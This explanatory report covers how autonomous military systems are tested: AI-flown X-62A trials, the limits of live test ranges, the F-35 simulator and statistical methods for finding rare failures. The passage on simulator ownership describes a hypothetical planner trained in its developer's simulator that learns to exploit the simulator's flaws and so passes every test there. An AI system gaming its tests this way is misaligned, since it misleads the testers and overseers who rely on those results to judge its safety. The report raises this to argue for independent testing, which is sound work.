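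The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train software on labelled examples, and does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, usually in simulation, and engineers often use it to teach machines to manoeuvre. If the boat's camera software came from supervised learning and its planner from reinforcement learning, the manual would cover only the camera software. DOT&E promised an update once test procedures for the excluded methods mature.

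The manual also leaves open how much testing is enough and tells test organisations to define their own criteria. It suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match real operations, but sets no threshold for either. This leaves the same room for disagreement as Directive 3000.09 does.

### AI pilots on the X-62A

The best-documented American flight trials of an autonomous combat system used the X-62A, or VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, ran the dogfighting trials under its Air Combat Evolution programme. The aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024). Two pilots in the cockpit watched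 the systems and switched between AI agents, the programs that flew the aircraft.

The team increased the danger in steps. The AI flew defensive manoeuvres, then offensive ones, and finally passed nose to nose with a crewed F-16. The jets reached 1,200 miles an hour and came within 2,000 feet of each other. At that speed an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second, so a safety pilot has very little time to notice and correct a mistake. Defense News reported that the pilots never had to take over.

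The 21 flights are a real achievement, but they support only a modest claim about reliability. Even if the system had not changed, 21 clean flights would still leave open a failure rate of up to 13% per flight by the zero-failure rule. Edwards Air Force Base, where the school is located, counted more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over those flights, and the pilots also switched between agents. The flights therefore make better sense as developmental testing than as repeated trials of one finished product.

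After the first flights, DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which it considered normal when software moves from simulation to a real aircraft. Its team valued the X-62A partly because engineers could learn from such differences and change the software faster than on other aircraft.

The score of the dogfights is not public. The Washington Times (2024) reported that neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory would say whether the AI or the human pilot had won. In an earlier simulator contest, an AI agent beat a human pilot in all five matches. But developers had not trained that agent to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, so its wins don't show how an agent that follows them would perform in the air.

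Flights continued in 2024, according to DARPA's programme page, *ACE*. On 3 May the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in the aircraft while AI agents manoeuvred it against a simulated threat. FlightGlobal reported that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls. The flight tested a real aircraft and real flight software, but the simulated opponent could do only what its programmers had included.

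Aircraft like the X-62A usually fly on simulated sensor data. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* defends the practice on the grounds that engineers can fix one problem at a time only if they hold everything else steady. Real sensor data are incomplete and noisy, so if an agent flew badly on them, engineers might not know whether the sensor or the agent was at fault.

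In April 2026, in a test series called HAVE HEAT, the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin tested an AI agent with data from a real sensor. An infrared sensor in a pod tracked a live T-38 jet, and the agent used the data to fly the X-62A into position to intercept. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts* attributes the same figures to the school and the company, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

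Lockheed Martin, which developed the agent, claims that its AI can do this "effectively and reliably". The trial is better evidence of effectiveness than of reliability. The company gives the number of intercepts but not the number of attempts. Even if the 27 intercepts came from only 27 attempts, all independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 10.5% at 95% confidence. If the weather and sensor settings on each flight largely decided the results, the trial would be closer to eight independent tests, and that upper limit would rise to 31%. The company also doesn't report that the T-38 used decoys or jamming, as an enemy fighter might.

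That same month, the school ran a second test series, called HAVE HOLIDAYS. It put an outside developer's agent on the aircraft and tested stronger safety rules that stop an autonomous vehicle from crossing limits set by its users. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reads like the school's own press release. It describes what the team installed and tested but gives no failure count.

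The Air Force is preparing to buy Collaborative Combat Aircraft, crewless jets intended to accompany crewed fighters. Defense Daily reported that the service might soon choose designs for the second increment. The X-62A's results can't be applied directly to these jets, because they are different aircraft and have no safety pilot to take over.

### Faults that need a real machine and a real crew

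A live trial can reveal interactions between parts that nobody thought to program into a simulation. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that subsystems can perform well separately and poorly together. For example, engineers may have to compress the patrol boat's neural network to fit the onboard computer. If the compressed network takes half a second longer to report a kayak, a boat moving at 30 knots travels almost 8 metres in that time, and the planner steers using an outdated position. The Department of Defense manual asks testers to consider how such compression affects the system in actual use.

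Maintenance can introduce faults. Suppose a mechanic replaces the boat's radar and mounts it two degrees out of line. A kayak 500 metres away then appears about 17 metres to one side of its true position. The software is unchanged, so it would still pass every simulated test that assumes a perfectly mounted radar. A long trial in which ordinary mechanics service the boat might expose the error, and might also show that the repair instructions are unclear.

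People also change how they use a machine as they get used to it. If a crew ashore gets an alarm whenever the boat mistakes a wave for a vessel, someone may turn the volume down after two weeks of false alarms, and the crew may then miss a real one. The manual therefore requires testers to examine whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. It also requires them to check the instructions and resources that users get for operating and maintaining the system.

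Trials reveal faults like these only if they last long enough and use typical crews. The X-62A flew with test pilots and a team of engineers close at hand, which was sensible for a risky experiment but shows little about how an ordinary squadron would manage. Live trials are useful even when nothing goes wrong, because engineers can check their simulations against the measurements. DOT&E considers digital models important for earlier testing but insists that testers combine them with live data.

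### What test ranges cannot reproduce

Testers often can't stage the most dangerous moments with real equipment. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, DOT&E's 2024 account of shortages at American test ranges, gives naval examples. Safety rules prevent target missiles from flying directly at crewed ships, so the Navy tests close-in defences on an old destroyer that it operates by remote control. In most torpedo tests, the unarmed weapon passes above or below the submarine, and the report says the Navy has no way to evaluate the final approach and impact. A dummy kayak lets testers run the patrol boat without endangering a real paddler, but it won't turn back across the boat's path as a frightened paddler might.

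Cost and time keep the number of repetitions low. The Air Force's 412th Test Wing at Edwards flies just over 1,900 test missions a year across all its programmes, according to the National Academies. Even if it devoted all of them to one system, it would need more than a year and a half to complete 2,995 missions. Small boats are cheaper to run than fighters, but each run still needs clear water, a target, working instruments and people to watch for stray traffic.

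A modern enemy's jamming is even harder to reproduce in a trial than a collision. In 2024, DOT&E reported that no American test range had the number or variety of transmitters needed to reproduce the radar, satellite-navigation and data-link jammers of an equally advanced opponent. Testers also struggled to jam and spoof satellite navigation often and on several ranges at once, partly because of civil aviation rules. The patrol boat could therefore pass a trial against one jammer running for an hour and later face dozens running all day.

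The shortage is one of realism as well as numbers. A modern radar processes the signals it receives and changes its behaviour when someone tries to jam it. DOT&E found that most of the equipment imitating enemy radars copies only the signals they transmit, not the processing behind them. A trial against such equipment can show whether a system copes with a known signal, but not how it would perform against an opponent that adapts.

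The ranges also have trouble recording what happened. DOT&E found that the quality of position data varied between ranges, and sometimes between vehicles in the same test, which made it difficult to reconstruct events. If the recorded positions of the boat and the dummy could each be wrong by 10 metres, a measured gap of 30 metres might be anything from 10 to 50, and testers would learn much less from the carefully chosen runs in fog. Jamming makes this worse if the recorders rely on satellite navigation. Instruments for capturing radio signals were also inadequate, so testers often could not establish why a system that depends on those signals had performed badly.

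Secrecy keeps some tests off open ranges. Other countries can intercept signals sent through open air or sea, so a force may not want to use its best jamming methods in a trial. It may also keep the results secret, because an enemy would benefit from knowing what weather a crewless boat can't handle. Outsiders therefore hear much more about successes than failures, which makes the public record a poor basis for estimating how such systems perform at their limits.

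With more money, ranges could fix some of these shortages by buying better jammers, more realistic targets and more accurate recorders, all of which DOT&E requested. But it would still be unsafe to aim a boat at a real paddler, and testers would still have to wait for fog. DOT&E judged that live testing alone was too slow and too restricted by safety rules to build confidence in how autonomous vessels perceive their surroundings. It called for a credible simulated range where the vessels' real hardware and software could face many more situations.

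## Why simulation is expected to carry more of the testing

DOT&E's request for a simulated range follows its chief scientist's earlier reasoning. In *Towards an Enterprise All-Domain M&S Environment for T&E*, Werner (2023) argued that environmental, financial, safety, secrecy and ethical limits make comprehensive live testing of new military systems impossible, so evaluators will have to depend more on simulation. His argument covers forces that work together on land, at sea and in the air, whether or not they use AI.

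The argument for testing the patrol boat more in simulation is that there are too many conditions to try at sea, some are too dangerous or too secret to stage, test ranges lack the enemy's equipment, and developers change the software faster than testers can repeat the trials.

### Testing the four premises

The number of conditions to test is the best reason to simulate. Fog and jamming would take 164 years to coincide in 2,995 real missions, but testers can switch on both in every simulated run. If each mission lasts six hours, a thousand computers running at normal speed would finish all 2,995 in 18 hours. If no mission failed, the results would support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate for that combination, though only for the simulated boat in the simulated strait.

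Even simulation can't cover every case. If each trial covers one minute at sea, a thousand computers running at ten times normal speed would need about six years to test all 30.5 billion combinations of fifteen factors, and more than 700 years if a second vessel were added to the scenario. Testers still have to choose which trials to run, often using search algorithms.

Crewed ships meet as many combinations of weather and traffic as autonomous ships do. The combinations that fall between the tested ones are more dangerous for autonomous ships, because neural networks are less predictable in them and no helmsman can step in.

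Danger and secrecy are reasons for simulation that have little to do with AI, since safety rules and the risk of eavesdropping also limit live trials of crewed ships. Removing the crew even makes some live trials easier, because a capsize would not endanger anyone on board. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, recommends that the Pentagon adapt its safety rules for tests to the different risks of uncrewed systems. Danger is still a good reason to simulate a near miss with a kayak, since a live trial could injure the kayaker, but it is a weaker reason to simulate the boat alone in a storm.

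The shortage of enemy equipment on ranges also affects both crewed and autonomous systems. A programmer can copy a simulated jammer fifty times for almost nothing, while a range would have to buy fifty real ones. But the programmer still has to know how the enemy's jammer behaves. If intelligence officers have never observed its wartime mode, both the simulation and any equipment built for a range will omit that mode.

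Rapid software change affects the testing of all modern weapons, especially those that use AI. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, by Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, reports that the US Navy updated the Aegis combat software on a warship at sea in 2024. Programmers can often trace the effects of a small change to ordinary code, but not those of retraining a neural network, so testers have more reason to repeat every test after retraining. They have time for only 300 missions at sea between monthly updates, but they could run 2,995 simulated missions within a day.

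That speed depends on the rest of the simulation staying valid. Testers can run a new planner in the existing simulated strait. But if the boat gets a new radar, engineers have to build a model of it and check that model against real echoes before anyone can rely on the results.

All four premises are broadly true, but they show only that live trials are insufficient. Simulation can fill the gap only if its results are also believable in conditions that nobody has tried live. Werner argues that well-established physical laws and a limited number of live measurements together allow credible forecasts outside the tested conditions. NASA tests small models of aircraft in a wind tunnel and scales the results to full size with a computer model of airflow, which it keeps checking against new measurements. American nuclear laboratories have relied on simulation since underground nuclear tests stopped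 in the 1990s, and they check it against current experiments and records of the old tests.

Both examples concern physics, and the same approach should work for the patrol boat's hull, since water pushes on a rudder in fog much as it does in sunshine. But no physical law predicts how a frightened paddler will turn or how a neural network will label a blurred kayak. Testers can at least run the actual network inside the simulation, so they don't need a law to predict its labels.

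### Inside a simulated strait

A simulation of the patrol boat repeats a short cycle, perhaps twenty times for each second of simulated time. First, a model of the surroundings moves the waves, fog and other vessels forward by a twentieth of a second. Sensor models calculate what the camera and radar would detect from the boat's position. The boat's software uses these images and echoes to set the rudder angle and engine speed. Finally, a model of the boat calculates how far it moves and turns.

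If there is no software to run early in a project, engineers can use a simple stand-in for the boat's decisions, which the Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing calls a cognitive model. It might consist of one rule, such as "stop when a vessel comes within 220 metres". With that rule, engineers can check whether the planned camera has enough range before anyone pays for it. The stand-in can't show whether the finished software will follow the rule, so the guidebook recommends putting the system's exact software into the simulation where practical.

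Tests that run that software on an office computer can still miss faults in the boat's own electronics. For a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers put the real onboard computer on a bench and connect it to the simulated sensors. If compressing the neural network has added half a second to its response, the delay will show up in this test. The bench can include other real parts, such as a radar processor or the motor that moves the rudder.

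The military also classifies simulations by the role people play. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment. For example, a crew at consoles might supervise a boat that exists only in software. In a constructive simulation, the people are simulated too, so a program might steer two hundred ferries and fishing boats using rules about how captains behave. Live, virtual and constructive testing combines both kinds of simulation with real equipment.

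| Form of testing | What is real | A question it can answer about the patrol boat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model of its decisions | Nothing | Would seeing a kayak at 220 metres leave enough room to stop? |
| Actual software in a simulated strait | The software | What does this version do when fog and jamming coincide? |
| Constructive runs, often faster than real time | Usually the software | How often does it collide in thousands of missions? |
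| Hardware in the loop | The software and onboard computer | Does it report the kayak in time to turn? |
| Virtual simulation | The crew ashore | Do they notice a mistake and take over? |
| Live, virtual and constructive mix | The boat at sea and some of the people | Can the real hull dodge a simulated ferry? |

For the last of these, the boat being tested might sail in empty water while a computer ashore sends it radar echoes from thirty simulated vessels. A tester could steer one of them, a fishing boat, into the test boat's path. The test boat would have to turn in real wind and waves, but a mistake would hurt nobody. Frank Kendall's flight in the X-62A was a test of this general kind.

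Such mixtures are difficult to build. According to the guidebook, common simulation platforms, such as the game engines Unity and Unreal Engine, handle rotation differently. If engineers convert rotations between two programs incorrectly, a ferry that turns to port in one may turn to starboard in the other. Simulating the camera's view is harder still, because engineers have to insert the ferry into live video with the right light, spray and motion. Testers can avoid this problem by adding the ferry directly to the boat's list of detected vessels. This tests whether the planner avoids a ferry on the list, but not whether the boat would have detected the ferry with its camera.

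### Why some software can't be hurried

Simulation is appealing in large part because it can run faster than real time. A simple program can simulate a six-hour mission in seconds. However, according to the Department of Defense guidebook, some autonomy software works properly only at normal speed, so faster runs may be less realistic.

Computation is one limit on how fast a simulation can run. Suppose the boat's camera takes a picture every 100 milliseconds and the neural network needs 80 milliseconds to process it. On the same computer, the simulation can run at no more than 1.25 times real-time speed without skipping pictures. A more powerful computer may help, but boats and aircraft often carry chips designed for a single task. In Werner's example, such a chip responds in under a microsecond, while an ordinary processor can take 50 microseconds or more. He adds that clever programming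 can't remove the difference, which is why detailed simulations need real hardware in the loop.

Speeding up a simulation can also change the decisions of software that works to a time limit. The boat's planner might compare possible courses for 100 milliseconds and then take the best one it has found. At normal speed, it can compare 500 courses. At ten times normal speed, 100 simulated milliseconds last only 10 real ones, so it compares about 50 and may choose a worse turn. The simulated boat could then hit a kayak that the real boat would avoid.

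Engineers can instead freeze the simulated strait while the planner computes. This gives the planner its full 100 milliseconds but makes the run take longer. It can also make the software look better than it is, because a real boat keeps moving while its computer works. If the planner sometimes needs 400 milliseconds, a boat travelling at 30 knots covers about 6 metres in that time, which the frozen simulation leaves out.

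Testers who must run a simulation at normal speed can run many copies in parallel, but this gets expensive when each copy needs real hardware. With ten onboard computers on test benches, the 2,995 missions would take 75 days instead of 18 hours. Tests with people are even slower, because a crew can't supervise a boat at ten times normal speed and needs sleep.

Werner suggests using results from hardware tests to train simplified models that run quickly. This is reasonable for a radar but riskier for the software that makes the boat's decisions, because the simplified copy may behave differently from the original in the unusual cases that testers are looking for.

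### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

The Pentagon has already relied on a simulator for part of a major operational test of the F-35, a stealth fighter with a single pilot. The simulator was the Joint Simulation Environment at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. It represents the jet and its mission systems with a model called F-35 In-A-Box, and uses other models for the surroundings, friendly forces and enemy weapons.

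F-35s flew many test missions over real ranges. In trials against air defences, they faced ground equipment that imitated enemy radar signals. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal year 2023, the test plan required another 64 missions against modern enemy systems that open-air ranges didn't have, so testers had to run those missions in the simulator.

Building a simulator that officials would trust took far longer than planned. An early test-office report, *F-35 JSF*, warned that the programme might fail to finish and validate the Verification Simulation, the predecessor of the Joint Simulation Environment. According to Schmidt and colleagues, the builders of the Joint Simulation Environment at first underestimated how complex a credible simulation had to be, then abandoned their original design and started again. *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation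 Capability* (Trimble, 2023) reported that the simulator was originally scheduled for 2017. In 2019 DOT&E reported that the government-led team had fallen significantly behind schedule but had made good progress in the second half of that year.

The rest of the operational test went ahead without the simulator. Pilots finished the last open-air trial in June 2021, and by then testers had also completed the required maintenance, cold-weather and cyber security work. For the next 27 months, only the simulator missions remained. Breaking Defense (2023) attributed the delays to technical problems and the pandemic.

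Officials finally accredited the simulator, with limitations, on 1 September 2023. Accreditation is the official decision that a simulation may be used for a stated purpose. The simulator still had 65 known deficiencies, some in the aircraft model and some in the models of enemy and friendly systems. DOT&E reviewed the team's planned workarounds and judged that the test would be adequate. The crews completed all 64 scored trials by 21 September, a date that Military Times' *F-35 program finishes years-late tests needed for full production* (2023) also gives. They defended against enemy aircraft in 11 trials and cruise missiles in 22, and combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences in the other 31.

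DOT&E sent its classified report to decision-makers in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March, according to the next year's edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. Officials had originally hoped to decide in December 2019, but Navy Times' *DOD delays key F-35 tests, lowering chance of 2023 production decision* (2023) reported that trouble with the simulator had repeatedly delayed the decision. Factories had meanwhile built more than 900 F-35s under the rules for early production. Schmidt and colleagues consider the finished simulator a gold standard, but add that the faults it revealed cost more to fix because so many aircraft already existed. The public can't check how the F-35 performed in the 64 trials or how much those trials influenced the decision.

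The F-35 case is more direct evidence for simulating enemy weapons than for simulating autonomy. Real pilots flew the simulated missions, so the simulator's builders didn't have to reproduce a pilot's judgement. A pilot can ignore a crudely drawn cloud that might mislead a neural network. A simulator for the patrol boat's camera therefore has to produce images realistic enough for a neural network, which the F-35 simulator didn't have to do.

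The F-35 trials didn't exploit the speed of simulation either, since testers chose the simulator for its realistic enemies. Even if the aircraft had succeeded in all 64 trials, and the trials had been independent and alike, the zero-failure rule would leave open a failure rate of up to 4.6%. The patrol boat is better suited to repeated simulation because its software can run a mission thousands of times with no effect from fatigue or memory of earlier attempts.

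The simulator has also lagged behind the aircraft's frequent software changes. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers fiscal year 2025, traces software release 30R08. The release first flew in a developmental test in December 2021, and its developers planned three versions but needed at least thirteen. Operational testers began dedicated flights with it in September 2025, but the programme didn't expect to have the matching simulator model accredited until early in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

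Money is part of the reason simulation is expected to carry more of the testing. DOT&E called it unacceptable that the F-35 programme had contracted for only one further simulation model of the aircraft after the one due in 2026, and recommended paying for a new model with every release. This also affects Britain and Australia, which now have members on the F-35's operational test team. The US Air Force is also opening a second simulation site, in Nevada, with up to twelve F-35 cockpits.

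### The case for keeping live trials

Critics of simulation can accept all four premises and still object that a simulation contains only what its builders knew or guessed. Suppose glare from low sun on wet salt blinds the boat's camera in one real mission out of 100, and the builders left this out. A million simulated missions without a collision would appear to rule out any collision rate above 3 in a million. Another million would tighten that bound without correcting the mistake, because every run would omit the glare. Live trials could expose the problem much sooner, since 300 missions at sea would have about a 95% chance of encountering it at least once.

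Schmidt and colleagues, who favour more simulation, share this concern. They warn that even a slightly inaccurate simulation can produce "rosy outcomes" that fail under combat stress. They also think the tools for automating realistic tests are too immature to replace live trials. Schmidt and Guertin both used to direct DOT&E, which gives them a professional interest in a strong test office but also let them see first-hand how programmes behave under pressure.

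Some programmes have used simulation too freely. In a passage reproduced by Wifcon, congressional negotiators complained that programmes were using models that had not been verified, validated or accredited "in lieu of real world testing". They responded with a provision giving test organisations access to the validation data. The Department of Defense guidebook also lists overreliance on simulated results as a risk and advises testers to use simulation to complement live testing, not replace it.

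American law sets a firmer limit: under section 4171 of Title 10, a major weapon programme can't go beyond low-rate initial production until it completes initial operational testing. An assessment based "exclusively" on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents doesn't count. The official text is in GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, and the copy in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, last updated on 22 September 2026, matches it. The rule dates back to at least 1998, when the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* quoted much the same wording and concluded that simulation is no substitute for operational testing.

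The word "exclusively" still allows programmes to do much of their testing in simulation. The F-35 programme complied because its pilots had also flown real missions, and the law doesn't say how many real missions are enough. The law also covers only major programmes and certain parts of them, so a small patrol-boat programme might fall outside it altogether.

Section 218 of Public Law 119-60, a December 2025 law reprinted by PolicyRisk, creates a wider exception. It sets up an alternative route for testing and exempts the programmes on it from initial operational testing under section 4171. The route covers programmes that the defence secretary selects and new programmes "relating to software and covered hardware". These programmes must still have a test strategy and keep their raw data. DOT&E can see all the data and report weaknesses to Congress, but it can't insist on a particular test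 or approve the plans in advance. The wording of the old bar is unchanged, but on a plain reading an exempt programme could reach full production without the operational test to which the bar applies. Many autonomous systems may qualify, depending on how officials interpret the definition.

The critics have a strong case against replacing live trials with simulation, but a weaker one against using both. Unless a condition such as fog combined with fifty jammers is simulated, it often won't be tested at all. The danger is that managers, especially those with tight budgets, will see good simulated results and cancel the sea trials that could have contradicted them. *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025) says that the defence secretary's restructuring cut DOT&E's resources by 80 percent, and warns against dismissing experienced testers before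 reliable automated tools exist.

Under their own proposal, people would design the tests and judge the results, while AI tools would coordinate simulations across several laboratories and search the data for anomalies. They want the tools themselves to be extensively validated, and they don't want a "black-box algorithm" to certify a weapon without human judgement. They would also let front-line units try small software updates under controlled conditions, with the option of going back to the old version. This would give testers more live data, but going back to the old version wouldn't undo harm already done, such as a boat hitting someone.

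### Who should own the simulator

The company that builds the patrol boat will probably have the most detailed simulation of it. Its engineers know how the radar works and can update the model whenever they change the software. But they also want the boat to pass, so the Department of Defense guidebook recommends independent simulators owned by the government. Section 4171 similarly keeps a contractor's employees out of the operational testing of the contractor's own major system and bars the contractor from helping to set the criteria for judging the results.

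Machine learning is another reason for testers to use a simulator independent of the developers'. If the developers trained the boat's planner by trial and error in their own simulator, the planner may have learned to exploit that simulator's mistakes. For example, if the simulated ferries always give way when the boat comes within 100 metres, the planner could learn to cut in front of them and would still pass every test in that simulator. Testers would be much more likely to catch this in a different simulator, where ferries don't give way as readily.

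The government can own a simulator and still depend on the manufacturer. NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, says the government leads the Joint Simulation Environment and largely designed and built its core components. The simulator accepts companies' proprietary models through connections that the government controls, provided officials understand the models well enough to accredit them. DOT&E reported in 2023 that licensing problems with F-35 In-A-Box had helped delay the simulator's modernisation. After the 64 trials, a joint Air Force and Navy organisation took over the environment and the enemy models, while the F-35 programme office kept control of updates to the aircraft model.

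A programme office has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract for the boat. The guidebook advises that contracts may need to secure access to the autonomy software for use in simulation. Without such a clause, the government may have no legal right to run the boat's software in its own detailed simulation of a strait.

CNAS proposes that the Pentagon provide common, validated simulation tools to its testers and to the companies developing AI systems, possibly including shared models of enemy weapons. This would save each programme from building its own tools and make results easier to compare. However, a mistake in the shared tools could affect every programme, and developers could tune their software to the shared tests. The Pentagon could reduce the risk of such tuning by giving developers the simulator but keeping some test scenarios secret, much as Manual 5000.101 already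 requires testers to withhold a set of test data from developers.

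## Searching simulations for rare failures

Testers with a good simulator of the patrol boat must choose which scenarios to run, either to find a collision so that engineers can fix its cause or to estimate how often collisions happen. Random runs are slow for both purposes. If the boat collides once in 100,000 simulated missions, testers will need about 100,000 runs on average to see one collision. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) distinguishes falsification, the search for individual failures, from rare-event estimation, which calculates how probable failure is. Both have faster methods than random runs, but testers can't use the result of one in place of the other.

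Tests of ACAS X, software that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend, have produced very different near-collision rates. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near collision in 18. A later prototype had a near collision in only about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters, across a separate set of nearly 6 million. The 18% is how often the search succeeded when an algorithm could pick the unluckiest movements for both aircraft, so it is almost useless for estimating the risk to passengers.

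### Steering a simulation towards failure

In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm chooses the disturbances in a simulation. A disturbance is anything random that affects the outcome, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a turn by another vessel. The algorithm needs a disturbance model, which gives the probability of each disturbance.

For the patrol boat, a run might start with a kayak 300 metres ahead. Every second, the algorithm picks a wave, a camera error and a movement of the kayak, and the boat's software responds. When the run ends, the algorithm receives a score, and over thousands of runs it learns which choices raise the score:

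score = ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂) + … + ln p(x_T) + (bonus for a collision, or −d for a miss by d metres)

Here p(x₁) is the probability of the disturbance in the first second, and so on up to the last second, T. The penalty for missing scores a pass at 10 metres as closer to success than one at 100. The bonus has to be large enough that causing a collision always takes priority.

The logarithms make the algorithm favor likelier collisions. Suppose it finds one in which the camera misses the kayak twice, with a probability of 5% each time, or 1 in 400 overall. In another, the paddler turns into the boat's path three times, with a probability of 1% each time, or one in a million overall. The logarithms add up to about −6.0 for the first collision and −13.8 for the second, so the first scores higher. Without these terms, the algorithm might return the second, which would teach the engineers very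 little.

The method doesn't require access to the software's internal state. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, so Lee and colleagues couldn't see its internal state. They instead had their algorithm choose seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random-number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the algorithm could replay an encounter up to a promising moment and then try different seeds. It kept a tree of the choices it had tried, returning often to branches with good scores and sometimes exploring those it had rarely tried.

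Each of the 100 searches used 2,000 iterations. A near collision meant two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain random sampling found no near collisions. In one encounter, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots reacted to their instructions. One pilot, now below the other aircraft, began to climb, and a change of instruction came too late.

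With three aircraft, the searches found near collisions in 25 out of 100 encounters. Some of these happened because ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. All three aircraft received conflicting messages and an instruction to follow the same climb rate, so they drew closer without gaining any vertical separation. The development team already knew about this fault and was working on it, but finding it is still good evidence that the method can find real design faults.

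A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret. For the 82 two-aircraft encounters in which the search found no near collision, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether none was possible or the algorithm had missed one.

An adapted version of the method compares two systems. It ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, in parallel and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. The patrol boat's testers could use this version after each monthly update to look for collisions that the new software causes but the old software avoids.

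### Finding where a small change flips the result

Boundary testing looks for pairs of similar scenarios with different outcomes. If an autonomous boat avoids a kayak at a visibility of 205 metres and hits it at 195, the boundary between success and failure lies between those two values. Engineers can compare the two runs to find out what went wrong, and test-range staff know which conditions to try at sea.

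*Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool for American test ranges that searches simulated scenarios. After some initial runs, the tool fits a statistical model that predicts the result of every untried scenario and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then runs new scenarios where the predicted result changes steeply or the uncertainty is large, and updates the model. Finally, a clustering program groups the runs by outcome and picks out pairs of neighbouring runs from different groups.

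The method saves many runs in simple problems, but adding factors soon increases the number of runs needed by more than the method saves. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) tested a later version on artificial functions with known boundaries. With two factors, it covered 90% of the boundaries in 500 runs, compared with 1,100 for evenly spread runs. With three factors, the figures rose to 12,100 and 26,200.

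Mullins then tested the software of an underwater vehicle in simulated missions that varied 18 factors, including the start time and the positions of obstacles. He collected about 850,000 valid runs by spreading the samples evenly and 883,000 with the adaptive search. The adaptive search put at least 50% more of its samples on the less common boundaries, but its runs were on average only about 10% closer to a boundary. That modest gain isn't surprising, since just three values for each of the 18 factors give 387 million combinations.

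The boundaries still revealed behaviour that would have been hard to guess. One pair of scenarios differed mainly in the time window in which the vehicle had to surface and transmit data. With the longer window, the vehicle wasted fuel trying to get past a barrier and failed its mission, but stayed safe. With the shorter one, it gave up on the barrier sooner and had enough fuel to finish the mission. It then got stuck between the barrier and a forbidden area, ran low on fuel, and crossed the forbidden area to get home.

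In November 2017, the team took five such pairs to the Navy's test range at Keyport, in Washington state. The real vehicle was slower than the simulated one, and in two pairs both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary. The boundary reappeared after the team reduced the starting fuel. Mullins reasonably counts the trials as a success because the vehicle showed every behaviour the team was looking for. But those two pairs are weaker evidence than a correct forecast would have been, because the team adjusted the fuel after seeing a mismatch.

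Random failures can also mislead a boundary search. If a boat fails at random in one run out of twenty, the algorithm treats each failure as a boundary and wastes runs around it. In Mullins's artificial tests, the search's performance dropped steeply as the rate of random errors rose from zero to 10%, although it still did better than spreading the runs evenly. Testers can repeat the runs on both sides of a suspected boundary before they trust it.

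Civilian researchers use the same idea for cars. In *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019) mapped the boundary for a car approaching a traffic jam. In *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) point out that most test generators throw away the runs in which the car succeeds. Their tool starts from those runs and changes the car's position, speed and direction until the driving becomes difficult.

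### From a failure to a failure rate

Neither kind of search measures how often the boat collides. Even the most likely collision can be a poor guide to the overall rate. One sequence of events with a probability of 1 in 10,000 matters less than a thousand different sequences with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each, which together cause a collision in 1 mission out of 100.

Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, cover three ways to estimate the rate. Plain sampling draws missions at random from the operational profile and divides the number of collisions by the number of runs. For n independent runs and a failure probability of p, the relative error is:

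relative error = √[(1 − p) / (np)]

The standard error as a share of the failure probability p is close to 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures observed, so testers need about 100 collisions for an error of 10%. If one mission in 100,000 ends in a collision, that takes about 10 million runs.

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. If a scenario x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the simulation, each run of it gets this weight:

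w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Testers add up the weights of the runs that failed and divide by the total number of runs.

For example, a boat might collide in 1 out of 10 missions in fog with jamming, and never otherwise. Those conditions occur in 1 mission out of 200, but testers put them into half of 1,000 simulated missions. Each run in fog with jamming therefore gets a weight of 0.005 / 0.5, or 0.01. If 50 of those 500 runs end in a collision, the estimated collision rate is 50 × 0.01 / 1,000, or 1 in 2,000 missions, which matches the true rate. The relative error is about 14%, and plain sampling would need about 105,000 runs to match it.

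The testers can also reuse these runs for a different operational profile by recalculating the weights, without any new simulation.

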